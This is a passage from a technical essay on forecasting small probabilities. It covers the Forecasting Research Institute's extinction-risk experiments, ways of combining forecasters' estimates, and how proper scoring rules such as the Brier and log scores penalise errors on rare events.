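The second version changed both the format and the examples, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which mattered more. One thought it was the format, because people see percentages in election forecasts and long odds in lotteries, so a 0.1 percent chance of extinction feels low while 1 in 1,000 feels high. Another expected the rare examples to matter more and proposed a test. One group would see rare examples written as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent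 for lightning, and the other would see odds for common events, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. If the examples mattered more, the first group should give the tiny answers.

A follow-up gave some support to the second reader. Karger's team removed the lowest examples and found that several people had been choosing the lowest number on offer. Karger said these people might be badly calibrated, or might only have meant that the risk was very low. If they only meant that the risk was very low, their numbers reflect the list of examples as much as their beliefs. But copying the president example cannot explain the medians, because at least half the respondents gave extinction a smaller chance than the one in that example. The respondents were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the new examples as a hint that their first answers were too high.

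Experts and superforecasters might react less strongly. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, argued that most of the experts already had thought-out views and that superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect, such as a drop of three orders of magnitude for superforecasters and four for experts, would still transform the risk estimates. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez in 2024, the institute had not tried the experiment on either group.

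The experiment shows that a small percentage from people who have not thought much about a subject can be almost meaningless. It does not show which answers were closer to the truth, since nobody knows the true chance of extinction. Karger suggests that models using such forecasts should include extra uncertainty to allow for the way the question was asked. For technological forecasts of 0.1 to 10 percent, a list of example events dominated by one-in-a-million chances could pull answers down for no good reason, so the examples should include probabilities both above and below the plausible range.

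### The low-probability project

In 2023 the institute announced a project to find better ways of asking for small probabilities. According to Morris, it would test whether well-paid top forecasters could judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether their judgements were accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the true chances. The institute was also testing new ways to ask, and was considering questions about whether an event is more or less likely than a known risk, such as being struck by lightning.

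Part of the motive was an argument by some advocates of the precautionary principle that, if forecasters can't tell 0.001 percent from 0.000001 percent, policymakers should treat the smaller forecast of a catastrophe as though it were the larger one. Pinsent objected that most of the errors are probably overestimates. Someone who believes 0.000001 percent may well say 0.001 percent, because that already sounds like almost nothing. The opposite mistake should be rarer, and a few cases of it would barely affect a median.

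By September 2024 the work included a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on low and medium probabilities. Karger reported that some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts of rare events than others. But the team had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold up or which method would work best.

Researchers can check such methods on questions with known answers, such as the chance of being killed by lightning or a falling fridge. Checking them on technological jumps is harder because no comparable statistics exist. Karger plans to work up to such jumps through questions of intermediate difficulty, such as the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning 50 years from now. That question has a base rate, but technology may change it.

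### Splitting an event and chaining its steps

A survey can divide an event into alternative scenarios and ask for the probability of each, but the total tends to be higher than a single estimate for the whole event. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance that a quantum computer will break a widely used form of encryption within three years. The survey then asks for the chance that each kind of machine will do it first in that period, listing superconducting circuits, trapped ions, neutral atoms and anything else. If the forecaster gives each of these 1 percent, the total is 4 percent. Each scenario brings a different story to mind, and the end-of-scale effect can inflate each of the four answers.

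Only one kind of machine can be first and the list covers every possibility, so the four answers must add up to the forecaster's answer for the whole event. If they don't, the forecaster should reconsider both the four answers and the answer for the whole event, and revise one or the other.

Scenarios that can happen together need a looser check. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the limits for two events A and B:

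max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)).

The total is at the lower limit when one event contains the other. It is at the upper limit when the two never happen together or when it is certain that at least one will happen. The same reasoning applies to longer lists. Four overlapping routes with a 1 percent chance each give a total between 1 and 4 percent, or 3.9 percent if they are independent. A forecaster who gives each route 1 percent but the whole event 0.5 percent has therefore made a mistake in at least one of the estimates.

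Pinsent suggests showing people what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1 percent to extinction from biological causes and 0.8 percent to extinction from natural pandemics implies that natural pandemics account for 80 percent of the biological risk. The two answers are coherent, but the person may not believe the 80 percent figure when they see it.

Breaking an event into a chain of necessary steps tends to lower its estimated probability. Ten steps with an 80 percent chance each give a product of 10.7 percent. A forecaster who is a little too cautious and gives each step 70 percent gets 2.8 percent. Each of the ten answers looks reasonable, but together they reduce the estimate to about a quarter of what it should be.

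Chains also give wrong answers when people ignore how the probability of one step depends on the earlier steps. Suppose a new superconductor has a 10 percent chance of being discovered and a 5 percent overall chance of reaching commercial power cables. Multiplying these gives 0.5 percent, which is too low because the 5 percent already includes the chance that the material is never discovered. The chain needs the chance of cables given a discovery, which is 50 percent here, and 10 percent times 50 percent gives the correct 5 percent. A chain can also leave out another route to the same result, such as a different material that makes the discovery unnecessary.

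A lower answer from a chain is sometimes an improvement. The XPT counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. Vasco Grilo, also commenting on Morris's post, pointed out that extinction by this definition requires the death of 99.99994 percent of the population, and guessed that many forecasters were thinking of losses between 99 and 99.99 percent. Grilo expected that separate questions about the intermediate stages would produce a much lower estimate. The estimate might fall because the questions help forecasters imagine such extreme losses, or only because more numbers below 1 are being multiplied together.

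To check a chain, the survey should ask for the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened, and separately for the chance of the whole event. The product of the step chances, plus the chance that the event happens only by a route outside the chain, should equal the direct answer. If people have given only the overall chance of each step, the limits for A or B apply to the failures. If five steps each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is between 10 and 50 percent. The chain therefore has a 50 to 90 percent chance of succeeding, while simple multiplication gives 59 percent. A forecaster who estimates 30 percent for the whole chain is being inconsistent with those five answers.

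### Testing the experts first

Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, tests experts on questions with known answers before relying on their forecasts. It works as follows.

1. The analyst writes the questions of real interest and a set of calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or will learn them soon, but the experts do not.
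2. Each expert answers all the questions with a distribution, usually by naming the values that he or she thinks the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. These three values create four bins, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time.
3. The analyst counts how many true answers fell into each bin and computes a score for statistical accuracy.
4. The analyst also scores informativeness, which is higher when the expert's distributions are more concentrated.
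5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, often dropping experts whose accuracy is below a minimum, and takes a weighted average of the distributions for the questions of interest.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) gives the formula for the accuracy score. Let N be the number of calibration questions, p the expected share of answers in each bin, and s the share that actually fell there. The statistic is

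2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

with the sum taken over the bins. The score is the chance of getting a statistic at least this large from an expert whose stated probabilities are correct, according to a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins.

With 20 calibration questions, an ideal expert has one true answer in each outer bin and nine in each inner bin, and scores 1. An expert with two in each outer bin and eight in each inner bin scores 0.62. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are so narrow that four true answers fall in each outer bin and six in each inner bin, scores about 0.006 and gets almost no weight.

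These scores assume that the calibration questions are independent. If several depend on the same unusual event, a perfectly calibrated expert can score very badly after a single surprise. Analysts can account for this in existing software by reducing the effective number of questions. Reducing it from 20 to 10 would raise the overconfident expert's score from 0.006 to about 0.10. The 2026 paper shows that this adjustment is a sound first approximation and explains how to estimate its size.

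The model was built for uncertain quantities, so a question about a jump has to be rephrased as one about a measurement, such as the highest superconducting temperature in 2030. The usual three values are too coarse for small probabilities. If the threshold for a jump is above an expert's 95 percent value, the analyst knows only that the expert gives the jump less than a 5 percent chance. The expert would also have to name a 99 percent value, but only one in a hundred true answers should lie above it, so 20 calibration questions can't show whether the expert places it well.

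Some protocols have experts discuss their forecasts before giving final ones, but discussion does not reliably produce agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of debate in the XPT did not materially move either the specialists or the superforecasters. In one partial exception, the superforecasters' median for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent, and the experts' fell from 6 to 3 percent. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger warned that news during the tournament could explain some of the change. Many participants also left before the end, including about half of the experts.

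### Combining five forecasts

Suppose five people estimate the chance of a technological jump at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 20 percent. The arithmetic mean is 4.7 percent, and 4 of those percentage points come from the 20 percent estimate. The median is 1 percent.

Another method averages the forecasts on the log-odds scale. The five log odds are −6.91, −5.29, −4.60, −3.89 and −1.39. Their mean is −4.41, which corresponds to odds of about 0.0121 and a probability of 1.2 percent. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds.

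Extremizing then moves the result further from 50 percent. Multiplying the log odds of −4.41 by 1.5 gives −6.62, or 0.13 percent. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of combining forecasts from language models, also considers the harmonic mean, which divides the number of forecasts by the sum of their reciprocals. Here it gives 0.37 percent.

| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.7% |
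| Log-odds mean | 1.2% |
| Median | 1% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.37% |
| Log-odds mean, extremized by 1.5 | 0.13% |

Only the first three methods would justify buying the precaution with an action threshold of 0.5 percent. Counting correct yes-or-no predictions can't settle which method is best, because all five results are far below 50 percent and so count as "no". Tammet and colleagues show the same problem with forecasts of 30 and 80 percent. Different rules combine these into values from 55 to 86 percent, which all count as "yes".

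Tammet and colleagues argue that the right rule for combining forecasts depends on where they came from. Averaging is correct when each forecast describes a different possible case, only one of which is real. Their example is a question about "Cambridge", which might mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30 percent chance of being true of one city and an 80 percent chance of being true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, the answer is 55 percent. The five forecasters' mean of 4.7 percent is therefore right if each relies on a different theory of the technology, exactly one is correct, and all five theories are equally likely to be correct.

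*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) proves that the mean forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, under both of the most common scoring rules. The proof does not establish whether the mean scores better than the median or the log-odds mean.

One careless answer can raise the mean far above several careful small ones. If four people say 1 percent and a fifth enters 50 percent to mean "no idea", the mean is 10.8 percent, while the log-odds mean is 2.5 percent and the median is 1 percent.

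Medians are the safest choice when some respondents may have misread the question or typed the wrong number. In the five-person example, the median would be 1 percent whether the highest forecast was 3 or 90 percent. This insensitivity is a drawback if the person who said 20 percent works in the laboratory and has seen an unpublished result. Before using a median, the organiser should ask people with outlying forecasts for their reasons.

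The log-odds mean treats a disagreement between 0.1 and 1 percent as almost as large as one between 1 and 10 percent. It makes sense when people have seen much the same evidence and differ mainly through random error in the order of magnitude. Tammet and colleagues find that it is exactly right for two forecasters who have the same evidence. They find it is also right for two who start from even odds and have independent evidence, but report log odds twice as large as that evidence justifies. If those two reported the justified log odds, averaging would understate their combined evidence.

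If the forecasters' evidence is independent, their log odds should be added instead of averaged, but the sum needs a correction. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) explains that a plain sum counts the forecasters' shared starting probability more than once. For the five forecasts, the plain sum is −22.1, or about one chance in four billion. This is far too low, because it counts the rarity of technological jumps five times. The correction subtracts the log odds of the shared starting probability four times, so that it counts only once.

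The result then depends heavily on that starting probability. If all five forecasters began at 1 percent, the combined forecast is 2.4 percent. Starting at 0.5 percent gives 29 percent, and starting at 2 percent gives 0.15 percent. A higher starting point turns more of the low forecasts into evidence against the event and makes the 20 percent forecast weaker evidence for it. Because base rates for technological jumps are so uncertain, this method is hard to defend unless the forecasters started from the same agreed number and then looked at separate evidence, which is not the case for forecasters who have read the same papers and debated each other for months.

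Studies cited by Tammet and colleagues found that extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. One justification is the end-of-scale effect. If people's answers are too close to 50 percent, a correction should move them away from it. But most questions in such studies have much less lopsided probabilities than 1 percent, so an extremizing factor that worked there may be far too strong for forecasts near 1 percent.

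The usual formula also assumes a starting point of 50 percent. If forecasters start from a 1 percent base rate and each find independent evidence, their combined forecast should be further from 1 percent than their average is. Pushing the log-odds mean of 1.2 percent away from 1 percent by the same factor of 1.5 raises it to 1.3 percent, while pushing it away from 50 percent lowers it to 0.13 percent. For rare events, extremizing away from 50 percent is defensible only with evidence that this group's small probabilities are systematically too high.

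Averages can also be unreliable when experts give single best guesses about quantities, such as the price of a new battery or the year it will appear. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined a large set of expert forecasts and found that the errors had very fat tails, so enormous errors were common enough to dominate an average. Simulations showed that averages of such guesses may never converge as experts are added. Adding experts or making the panel more diverse made the results worse, whatever weights the analyst used.

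Probabilities can still be averaged, because they can't go above 100 percent. With five forecasters, changing one person's answer can move the mean by at most 20 percentage points. Cooke found that larger and more diverse panels did improve statistical accuracy when the experts gave probabilistic forecasts, and that weighting experts by their measured performance improved the results further. A survey about a technological record should therefore ask each expert for a distribution, combine the distributions, and calculate the chance of a jump from the combined distribution.

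Answers of exactly zero need their own rule because zero is infinitely far from every other probability on the log-odds scale. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* follows the convention that a single zero makes the combined forecast zero unless someone has answered 100 percent, so one person can veto the whole group. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT answers, leaves zeros out when it calculates typical forecasts, which removes the veto but also discards the most sceptical answers.

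If the person who said 0.1 percent had said zero, the log-odds mean of the five forecasts would be zero under the first approach and 2.2 percent under the second. Treating the zero as 0.01 percent would give a mean of 0.76 percent. An organiser can avoid most of this problem by asking anyone who enters zero whether they mean the event is impossible or just less likely than the smallest nonzero number the form accepts.

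## Choosing a scoring rule for rare events

Organisers usually score forecasts after a question resolves, so forecasters need to know the formula in advance. The two most common choices, the Brier score and the log score, both give forecasters a reason to report what they believe. But they differ greatly in how much they penalise a forecast of 0.3 percent when the true chance is 3 percent, and so in how much effort it is worth making to distinguish between those probabilities.

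### Proper and improper rules

A scoring rule converts a forecast q and an outcome y (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) into a penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report raises it. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, point out that counting the forecasts on the wrong side of 50 percent is proper but not strictly proper, because it treats forecasts of 0.1 percent and 10 percent alike.

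The Brier score is (q − y)². Someone who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, so the expected penalty is lowest when q = p. Any other report raises the expected penalty by (q − p)².

The log score is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and the slope of this expression with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is again at q = p. Any other report adds

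p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Paying forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened gives them a reason to misreport their beliefs. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) illustrates this with a weather forecaster who believes there is a 70 percent chance of sun, 20 percent of cloud and 10 percent of rain. The forecaster expects a payment of 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 for reporting those probabilities, but 0.70 for reporting that sun is certain. Similarly, someone who believes a rare event has a 3 percent chance of happening expects 0.942 for saying so and 0.97 for saying zero. Anyone who believes an event's probability is below 50 percent maximises their expected payment by reporting zero, so the organiser would learn nothing about small probabilities.

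### The same error at 3 percent and at 50 percent

Suppose the true chance of a technological jump is 3 percent and a forecaster says 0.3 percent. The expected Brier penalty rises by (0.03 − 0.003)², or 0.00073. Saying 52.7 percent when the true chance is 50 percent raises it by the same amount, because both forecasts are off by 2.7 percentage points. Under the log score, the tenfold underestimate raises the expected penalty by 0.042 and the mid-range error raises it by 0.0015, a ratio of 29 to 1.

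| True chance | Forecast | Expected cost, Brier | Expected cost, log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.7% | 0.00073 | 0.0015 |
| 3% | 5.7% | 0.00073 | 0.0081 |
| 3% | 0.3% | 0.00073 | 0.042 |
| 3% | 0% | 0.0009 | Infinite |
| 3% | 30% | 0.073 | 0.25 |

Scores can be compared only within a column. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves a rule proper and does not change the rankings, so the larger numbers in the log column do not by themselves mean that the log rule is stricter.

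Tammet and colleagues explain the log score in terms of money. A bettor divides all their wealth between the two outcomes of each question in proportion to the forecast. Suppose two people start with the same amount and bet this way on 100 events in turn, each with a 3 percent chance, and three happen. Whatever odds the bookmaker sets, the bettor who forecast 0.3 percent each time ends up with 1.4 percent as much money as the one who forecast 3 percent. An error of the same size, 2.7 percentage points, matters much less for even-chance events. If 50 out of 100 happen, a bettor who forecast 52.7 percent each time ends up with 86 percent as much as one who forecast 50 percent.

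*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on prediction tournaments, approximates the expected penalty for a small error as half the squared error multiplied by a sensitivity that depends on the scoring rule. For the Brier score the sensitivity is always 2. For the log score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at 50 percent and 101 at 1 percent. Under the log score, the expected penalty for an error of a tenth of a percentage point is about 25 times as large at 1 percent as at 50 percent.

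The direction of an error matters too. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that an overestimate and an underestimate of equal size have the same expected Brier score, but the one closer to 50 percent has a better expected log score. In the table, 5.7 and 0.3 percent are equally far from the true probability of 3 percent, but under the log score the underestimate adds five times as much to the expected penalty.

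The result reverses if errors are measured as ratios. When the true chance is 1 percent, forecasting 10 percent raises the expected log penalty by 0.071, while forecasting 0.1 percent raises it by 0.014. The increase is about five times as large for the tenfold overestimate as for the tenfold underestimate, and under the Brier score it is 100 times as large. An organiser who worries mainly about people understating a risk by orders of magnitude may find that even the log score penalises such errors too lightly.

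### Comparing two forecasts of one event

On one question in the XPT, superforecasters gave an advance a 2.3 percent chance, and experts gave it 8.6 percent.

| Rule and outcome | Penalty for 2.3% | Penalty for 8.6% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, event happens | 0.955 | 0.835 | 0.119 |
| Brier, event does not happen | 0.0005 | 0.0074 | 0.0069 |
| Log, event happens | 3.77 | 2.45 | 1.32 |
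| Log, event does not happen | 0.023 | 0.090 | 0.067 |

Under every strictly proper rule, the higher of two forecasts scores better if the event happens and the lower scores better if it doesn't, so a single outcome is little evidence of which group judged the chance better. The higher forecast's advantage from one event offsets its disadvantage from about 17 non-events under the Brier score and about 20 under the log score.

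Over many similar questions, the two forecasts would tie under the Brier score if about 5.5 percent of the events happened, the midpoint between 2.3 and 8.6. Under the log score they would tie at about 4.8 percent. If exactly five of 100 events happened, the group that always said 2.3 percent would have the better Brier score, and the group that always said 8.6 percent the better log score. An organiser who chose the rule after seeing the results could therefore decide which group won.

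### A score as a sum of decisions

A representation published by Schervish in 1989 explains where these differences come from. It uses one hypothetical user of the forecast for each action threshold c between 0 and 1. Each user takes a precaution if the forecast is above their threshold, with a loss of c for a needless precaution and 1 − c for a missed event. As Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, every proper score amounts to a weighted sum of these users' losses, apart from some technical exceptions.

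Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, writes the sum as two integrals. If w(c) is the weight on threshold c, the penalty for a forecast q is

- ∫ c w(c) dc from 0 to q if the event does not happen, because users with thresholds below q acted needlessly
- ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc from q to 1 if the event happens, because users with thresholds above q failed to act.

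A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, and the integral for a non-event is then q². A weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the log score.

If the true chance is 3 percent and the forecast is 0.3 percent, only users with thresholds between those numbers make the wrong decision, just as only those with thresholds between 50 and 52.7 percent do if the true chance is 50 percent and the forecast is 52.7 percent. The Brier score counts the two ranges equally because they are equally wide. The log score gives a weight of 101 to a user with a 1 percent threshold and 4 to a user with a 50 percent threshold.

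The log score spreads its weight evenly over log odds, so thresholds from 0.1 to 10 percent get slightly more total weight than thresholds from 10 to 90 percent. Under the Brier score, the lower range gets only about an eighth as much weight as the higher one.

The representation also explains the break-even frequencies. The choice between forecasts of 2.3 and 8.6 percent affects only users whose thresholds lie between them, and the break-even frequency is the weighted average of those thresholds. The log score puts more weight on the lower thresholds, which reduces the average from 5.5 to 4.8 percent. An office with a 0.5 percent threshold would act on either forecast, so the choice does not affect it.

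An organiser can compare forecasters without committing to one set of weights. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting each forecaster's average loss at each threshold, which gives a Murphy curve. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster has the better score under every proper rule. If the curves cross, the graph shows which users each forecaster would serve better.

### Putting weight on the thresholds that matter

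The beta family of scores lets an organiser choose the weights with two numbers, α and β. The weight on threshold c is

c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1).

Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor, and letting both fall to 0 gives the log score. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use the family to score AI agents' running estimates of their chance of completing a task. They test the Brier score, the log score and a version with α = 2 and β = 4.

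That version would be a poor choice for technological jumps. Its weight peaks at a threshold of 25 percent, and only 8 percent of it falls on thresholds below 10 percent, compared with 10 percent for the Brier score. Setting α = 1 and β = 20 would put 88 percent of the weight on thresholds below 10 percent but almost none on those in the middle, so a forecaster would lose almost nothing by saying 80 percent instead of 50.

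Combining two sets of weights avoids this. Suppose half the total weight is spread evenly, as in the Brier score, and the other half follows the version with β = 20. On the Brier scale, forecasting 0.3 percent when the true probability is 3 percent would then add 0.0062 to the expected penalty. That is 17 times the amount added by forecasting 52.7 percent when the true probability is 50 percent. The same ratio is 1 under the Brier score and 29 under the log score. A forecast of zero for an event that happens would receive a penalty of about 1.45 instead of an infinite one.

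Sharma gives a method for choosing the weights when an organiser is unsure which thresholds users have. The method starts with several plausible distributions of thresholds, takes the highest value among them at each threshold, rescales the result, and raises any part below a minimum weight. The minimum keeps the rule strictly proper everywhere. For a given total weight, this method gives the tightest possible bound on users' worst-case losses when the penalty is small. In Sharma's example, the bound was 30 percent tighter than the Brier score's.

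Better guarantees did not reliably produce better forecasts. Sharma used four scoring rules to train statistical models on simulated data. The log score led to the smallest losses when the model had the right form, and averaging the threshold distributions did about as well as the new method when the model had the wrong form. The forecasts came from models fitted to 1,500 cases, so the experiment provides no evidence about how people would respond. The best reason to choose custom weights is that an organiser knows who will use the forecasts. The organiser has to choose the weights before forecasting starts.

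### The objection to the Brier score

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. Suppose an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and one forecaster says zero while another says 1 in 400. Compared with forecasting the true chance, saying zero worsens the expected Brier score by 0.000001 and saying 1 in 400 worsens it by 0.00000225, so the forecaster who called the event impossible gets the better expected score. Jewson considers the zero a failure and the other forecast a reasonable attempt. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that, for any true chance below 50 percent, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true chance.

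Part of this objection fails because the Brier score is proper. Neither forecaster in the example gave the true probability, and one who did would have a better expected score than both. A forecaster who believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 also expects a worse score from rounding it down to zero. But the expected loss is only one millionth, so the Brier score gives forecasters almost no reason to work out whether a chance is 1 in 1,000 or much smaller.

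Properness also does not determine which of two wrong forecasts is better, and organisers usually have to compare forecasts that are all somewhat wrong. Users' thresholds for acting help with this comparison. The forecast of zero misleads users who should act at any probability above, say, 0.05 percent, while the forecast of 1 in 400 misleads those with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.25 percent. Jewson's argument concerns forecasts whose users cannot specify their decisions in advance, and giving small thresholds extra weight is reasonable in that case.

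Jewson recommends comparing forecasts by likelihood, the probability they gave to everything that happened, which is equivalent to the log score. Jewson's main example compares forecasts of zero and 25 percent for an event with a 10 percent chance. Likelihood favours the 25 percent forecast only if the event happens at least once, although Jewson concludes that it does so in every sample. A 1-in-1,000 event has a 90 percent chance of never happening in 100 trials, in which case a forecaster who said zero gets a perfect log score.

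### Infinite penalties, floors and limits

If an event happens after a forecaster has given it a probability of zero, the log penalty is infinite, and the forecaster's average stays infinite however good the later forecasts are. Dimitriadis and colleagues report an example from a comparison of solar-flare forecasts for 2016 and 2017. Forecasts from the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better average Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But the agency's average log score was infinite because it had ruled out at least one outcome that happened. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that under the log score a mistaken zero is "an unforgivable sin", even when the event was extremely improbable.

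The log score is also sensitive to careless errors when the mistaken forecast is above zero. Suppose someone believes 1 percent but types 0.01 into a box that expects percentages, and the event happens. The mistake raises the log penalty from 4.6 to 9.2. This increase equals the total expected penalty from about 82 correct forecasts of 1 percent. Under the Brier score, the same mistake would add only as much as the expected penalty from about two such forecasts.

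A common fix is to set a minimum on the probability used to score the outcome that occurred. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, considers a minimum of 0.1 percent and shows that the resulting score is no longer proper. The penalty when an event happens cannot exceed 6.9, so a forecaster who believes the probability is below 0.1 percent can report zero without increasing that penalty, and will score slightly better if the event does not happen.

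The floor also distorts forecasts from people whose beliefs are above it. Someone who believes the probability is 0.2 percent expects a penalty of 0.0144 for reporting 0.2 percent and 0.0138 for reporting zero. Zero is the best answer for anyone who believes the probability is less than about 0.27 percent. A floor meant to make the score safe for small probabilities would thus encourage forecasters to report many of them as zero.

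Restricting the forecasts themselves does less harm. If the organiser treats every answer below 0.1 percent as 0.1 percent, and every answer above 99.9 percent as 99.9 percent, the same limits apply whether or not the event happens. A person who believes the probability is 0.05 percent cannot gain by saying zero, because both answers count as 0.1 percent. The rule is still proper, though no longer strictly proper, since all answers beyond the same limit receive the same score. Tammet and colleagues use limits of one in a million and 999,999 in a million, which cap the penalty at 13.8. If the forecasts of interest lie between 0.1 and 10 percent, a lower limit of 0.01 percent would cap it at 9.2 without changing any of them.

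Another solution is to choose weights that grow as c approaches zero but remain finite. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the weight (c + ε)^(−α), where ε is a small positive number. The exponent α controls how the score balances underestimates against overestimates by the same factor. The score penalizes the two about equally when α is 1.5, and penalizes underestimates more when α is higher. The log score's weights near zero behave like those with an α of 1, so even the log score penalizes tenfold underestimates less than tenfold overestimates.

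Parulekar and Liu tested two methods of estimating how often small language models produce particular rare outputs, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One method tended to overestimate. It ranked behind the other when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, but could rank ahead when underestimates were penalised much more. The researchers knew the true probabilities, which nobody does for a technological discontinuity. But the result shows that which forecaster ranks best can depend on the relative penalties for the two errors, so an organiser should state those penalties before ranking anyone.

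### Scores that depend on other forecasters

A rule can also become improper when it compares forecasters with one another. One example is the parimutuel gambling score, modelled on betting pools, which an international project used to test earthquake models. If p is the probability a model gives to an earthquake and m is the average probability across all the models, the model's reward is p/m − 1 when an earthquake happens and (1 − p)/(1 − m) − 1 when one does not. The models' rewards add up to zero.

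Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper with three or more competitors. Suppose the true chance is 1 percent and three forecasters say 0.1, 1 and 5 percent. Their average, 2.03 percent, is too high, so the score favours forecasts below it. The forecaster who said 0.1 percent, a tenfold underestimate, has an expected reward of 0.010, nearly twice the 0.005 for the one who was exactly right. The forecaster who said 5 percent has an expected reward of −0.015.

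With only two competitors, the gambling score is proper and agrees on average with the Brier score. But it becomes biased again if the organiser scores each model separately against a reference model and then ranks the models. Serafini and colleagues calculated how the scores would perform across 10,000 places, each with a 0.1 percent chance of an earthquake. They compared a model that gave the correct chance with one that gave a third of it, using a reference model that gave five times the correct chance. They declared a winner only when a confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero.

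The gambling score would pick the wrong model in 33 percent of samples and almost never the right one. The Brier score would pick the right model in 21 percent of samples and the log score in 30 percent. Each would pick the wrong one in only 0.05 percent, and the remaining samples would have no clear winner. The log score does better here because it is more sensitive to forecasts that are too close to zero.

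An organiser can safely compare forecasters by calculating each person's Brier or log score separately and then subtracting one from another. The scores remain proper as long as forecasters care about their own expected score, but prizes for rank give them the goal of placing highly instead.

### Scoring only the events that happened

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains why asking who predicted a technological surprise is a bad way to find good forecasters. If forecasters are scored only on events that happened, their best strategy is to give every event a 100 percent chance. Suppose there are 100 possible breakthroughs, each with a true chance of 1 percent, and one happens. A forecaster who gave each of them 50 percent gets a log penalty of 0.69 for that one, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster, who gave each of them 1 percent, gets 4.6. The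 penalties for the other 99 would show that the first forecaster was far worse, but they are left out when people look only at the breakthrough that happened.

Giving extra weight to events that happened causes a milder form of the same problem. If an event counts ten times as much as a non-event, someone who believes 1 percent minimises the expected penalty by reporting 9.2 percent, under both the Brier and log scores. In general, forecasters minimise the expected penalty by multiplying their probability for each outcome by its weight, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent.

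Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated values. One forecaster had the best possible information, another knew only the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" took the best forecast and shifted it far upwards. Their average log scores, where lower is better, were 1.22, 1.42 and 5.90 across all values. On the top 5 percent of values, the scores were 2.30, 3.03 and 1.88, so the extremist came first. The effect disappeared when the best forecast was very precise. Technological jumps are hard to predict, so alarmists are likely to score well if forecasts are judged only on the jumps that happened.

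An organiser can avoid the problem by selecting cases before their outcomes are known. A fair review covers every forecast below 5 percent, not just those for breakthroughs that happened. The threshold weights also avoid the problem because they depend on which probabilities matter to users, not on what happened.

A similar solution works for forecasts of a measured quantity. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for the question "will the value be at most z?" over every possible z. An organiser who cares about record-breaking values can give more weight to high values of z, and the score remains proper. In the simulation, such weighted scores returned the best forecaster to first place.

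But such weights may not make it easier to identify the better forecaster. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct distribution with one that had heavier tails, and found that tests based on the ordinary log score detected the difference at least as well as tests based on weighted scores. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, statistical theory implies that the most powerful test compares their likelihoods over all the data, so discarding some of the data can only weaken the test. In practice all the forecasts are somewhat wrong, so weights can still be useful for expressing which errors matter.

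### The tail of a continuous forecast

When experts give a full distribution, such as one for the highest superconducting temperature in 2030, no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong kind of tail. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes Brehmer and Strokorb's proof of this. The true distribution gets the best expected score, but one can always construct a forecast with the wrong kind of tail that scores almost identically in expectation, because it goes wrong only at very extreme values. Giving more weight to extreme values does not solve the problem, and Allen and colleagues prove that using a collection of scores does not either.

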